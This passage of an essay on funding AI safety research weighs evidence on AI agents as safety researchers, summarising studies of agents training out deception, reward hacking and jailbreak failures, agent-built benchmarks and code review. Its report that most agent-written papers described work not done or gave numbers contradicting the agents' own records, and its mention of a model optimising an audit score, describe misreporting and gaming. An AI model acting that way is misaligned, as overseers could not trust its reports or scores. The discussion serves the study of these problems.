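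AI safety also has an advantage that vaccine research lacked, which is a very large neighbouring field whose researchers already have much of the right training. If 50,000 people could do competent machine-learning research, moving 1% of them into safety would add 500, nearly doubling the 600 or so technical staff in McAleese's count. Doubling a workforce the size of the NIH's would have meant finding tens of thousands of scientists. Moving into safety would also be a smaller change of subject for machine-learning researchers than moving to COVID-19 was for most of the researchers who did so. And because safety is a small field, it could grow several times over before noticeably raising machine-learning salaries.

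Newcomers would be most useful at first on problems with a clear test, because they could see for themselves whether their work had succeeded. On other problems, they would still depend on the field's few experienced researchers to judge whether a promising result meant anything.

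## Tests of AI systems as additional safety researchers

AI systems could also join the field as researchers, and a funder could rent thousands of copies without waiting for anyone to finish a doctorate. If they can do useful safety research, short-timeline work can absorb much more money than it could with human researchers alone, and early field-building matters less. AI companies are already counting on this. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*.

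### Ten failures that already had tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. They chose ten failures that other researchers had already built tests for. Five were deception, hallucination, social bias, power seeking and privacy violations. The others were sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), concealing uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads).

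Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the copies could see one another's scores and code.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

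The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, they also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents had probably done more than learn to pass particular tests.

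For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

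Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing how they scored and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Noise of that size can't explain the result on deception, but the agents' chance to learn from feedback might explain much of it. A fairer comparison would give people the same feedback on their scores and the same 48 hours.

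A funder may care more about cost. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. Five copies running for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though this excludes the computing power for training the models. Even if the agents were somewhat worse than people, a funder could buy many more attempts within days.

It is less clear how much extra copies would add. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so a sixtieth copy might mostly repeat what others had already tried.

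Success on a test may also fail to carry over to real products. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine Claude agents beat a human team at using a weaker model to train a stronger one, but The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared in production. In the newer study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how well the resulting model would behave elsewhere.

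### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the more open-ended task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data fed to a model for tables. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits for each question. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

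The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents usually added caveats instead of trying something new.

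Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, so a larger grant would probably have made no difference. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole budget in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a person given six days might have failed too. But the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, which more time wouldn't necessarily have fixed.

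A larger test in October had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, pursuing unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The check was strict. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an AI model did the grading, and a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. The papers were also in fields such as quantum computing and chemistry, not AI safety. Still, a funder who bought research of this quality would have to pay someone to find the 21 papers that passed the integrity check.

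### Who designs the tests

People had already built the tests that gave Chen and colleagues' agents a score to improve. After the earlier experiment with nine agents, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If agents could also design good evaluations, people would have much less to do.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta in which the company's model Muse Spark 1.1 built benchmarks for AI research agents. Working alone, it built one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which leaves almost no room to tell good systems from better ones. Claude scored 83 on the benchmark Muse Spark built when a person described the aim in one sentence, and 66 on the one it built when a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. On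 a second topic, the detailed help lowered the score less, from 91 to 84.

These figures come from benchmarks of only ten tasks each and a single run without human help. A hard benchmark may also measure the wrong thing, although Li and colleagues used AI judges to check for invalid tasks. But the results suggest that a sentence of guidance adds little, and that an expert has to spend considerable time on the details.

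In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI to automate experiments fairly soon, because they need much the same skills as research on AI capabilities. Conceptual research is harder to automate, since it offers no clear signal of progress. As experiments become easier to run, better measures become more valuable, because they set the experiments' goals. Cotton-Barratt also warns that optimising for poor measures could leave a system less aligned than following people's best guesses would.

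### Whether reviewers run short

Someone also has to check what the agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at a mid-sized software company, so its evidence concerns ordinary software, not safety research. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

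By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up for much of this decline, reviewing 84% of changes.

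Less human review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Engineers reversed about the same share of changes as before, though this measure misses many kinds of defect. Reducing review may be riskier in safety research, because a bad code change often breaks something that a user notices, whereas a flawed argument that a model is safe may cause no visible trouble until the model is powerful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-check problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers confident that a misaligned system was aligned.

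*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed changes with signs of AI authorship less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes.

The software company's spending also suggests steep diminishing returns. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on its main AI coding tool rose about twentyfold, while changes per developer rose about 1.7 times. If the same relationship held throughout, each doubling of spending would have come with about 13% more changes, compared with the 23% more research that Cook and Corlouer assumed for each doubling. The 13% is probably too low, because some of the spending replaced an older tool and the changes got larger.

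Expert time could limit how much AI labour adds to safety research. Suppose a project takes an expert 100 hours, including 20 to choose the question and check the result. If agents do the other 80 hours of work, the expert can complete at most five times as many projects, however many agents are available. If choosing and checking take 50 hours, the expert can complete at most twice as many. A field with 100 such experts could do the work of 200 to 500 experts, which is a large gain but much less than the supply of agents would allow.

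AI reviewers could raise this limit by reducing the time experts spend checking. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the human graders agreed. But both final papers were poor, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

### Handing over unfinished research

If AI systems will soon do research, people might start projects that they can't finish before AI research is automated. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes this case for agent foundations and other theory that might take people decades to complete. Even a very incomplete research agenda gives later AI systems a direction to pursue. Without one, people would have to rely more heavily on the systems' own judgement about what to study.

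Charbel-Raphaël, one of the commenters, agrees that half-finished theory is probably better than nothing, but thinks short timelines reduce its usefulness by "probably a factor of 10". He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. He says theory takes time away from work on current models or policy, and that a mistaken agenda could lead later systems to entrench bad ideas. He also suspects motivated reasoning, since the argument for half-finished theory gives theorists a reason to continue what they were already doing.

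Suppose he is right, and a piece of theory is worth 10 units if automation is far off and 1 if it is near. Someone who puts the chance of near automation at 25% should value the theory at 7.75 units, compared with 7.5 if nobody could hand it over. At a 90% chance, the values are 1.9 and 1. The handover argument therefore matters most to people who are confident in short timelines. They should still compare the theory with work designed for a near deadline, which may be worth far more than 1.9 units.

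Another commenter argues that if the leaders of AI companies don't respect a research agenda, the companies' AI agents may never work on it, so theorists should work to make their case credible. Others disagree about whether outsiders could do the research themselves with publicly available models, or whether companies would keep most of their computing power for their own projects.

Tests of AI agents offer some evidence about what researchers should leave for later systems. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started with a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so later systems may not need early human ideas when a problem has a good test. For problems without one, the closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that detailed instructions helped much more than a single sentence did. A theorist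 who expects to run out of time may therefore do more good by specifying what would count as progress than by leaving a list of promising ideas.

### What extra money can buy

Money can already buy AI labour to write code, run experiments and, when a good test exists, search for training methods. Experts still have to choose the questions, design most of the tests, recognise when an approach has failed and judge results that have no score. These findings come from models available in 2026, and within a year better models could change which tasks need experts.

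Short-timeline work on measurable failures can therefore use more money than you would expect from the number of trained people. But cheap labour from AI agents makes this work less neglected. If people would have done 100 person-years of it by the deadline and agents add the equivalent of 400, under logarithmic returns one more person-year is worth a fifth of what it would be without the agents. A researcher who can do something the agents can't should probably do that instead.

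The effect of automation on field-building depends on what people train to do. AI may replace junior staff who run routine experiments, as the people MATS interviewed expected, but people who can design tests and check results will have far more labour to direct. Those skills take longer to learn, so starting early still makes sense if automation is a decade away. Slower progress would also give funders more time to buy AI labour, as MacAskill and Taylor expect. If automation is two years away, funders would do better to pay experienced researchers to write tests now, while agents still have time to use them.
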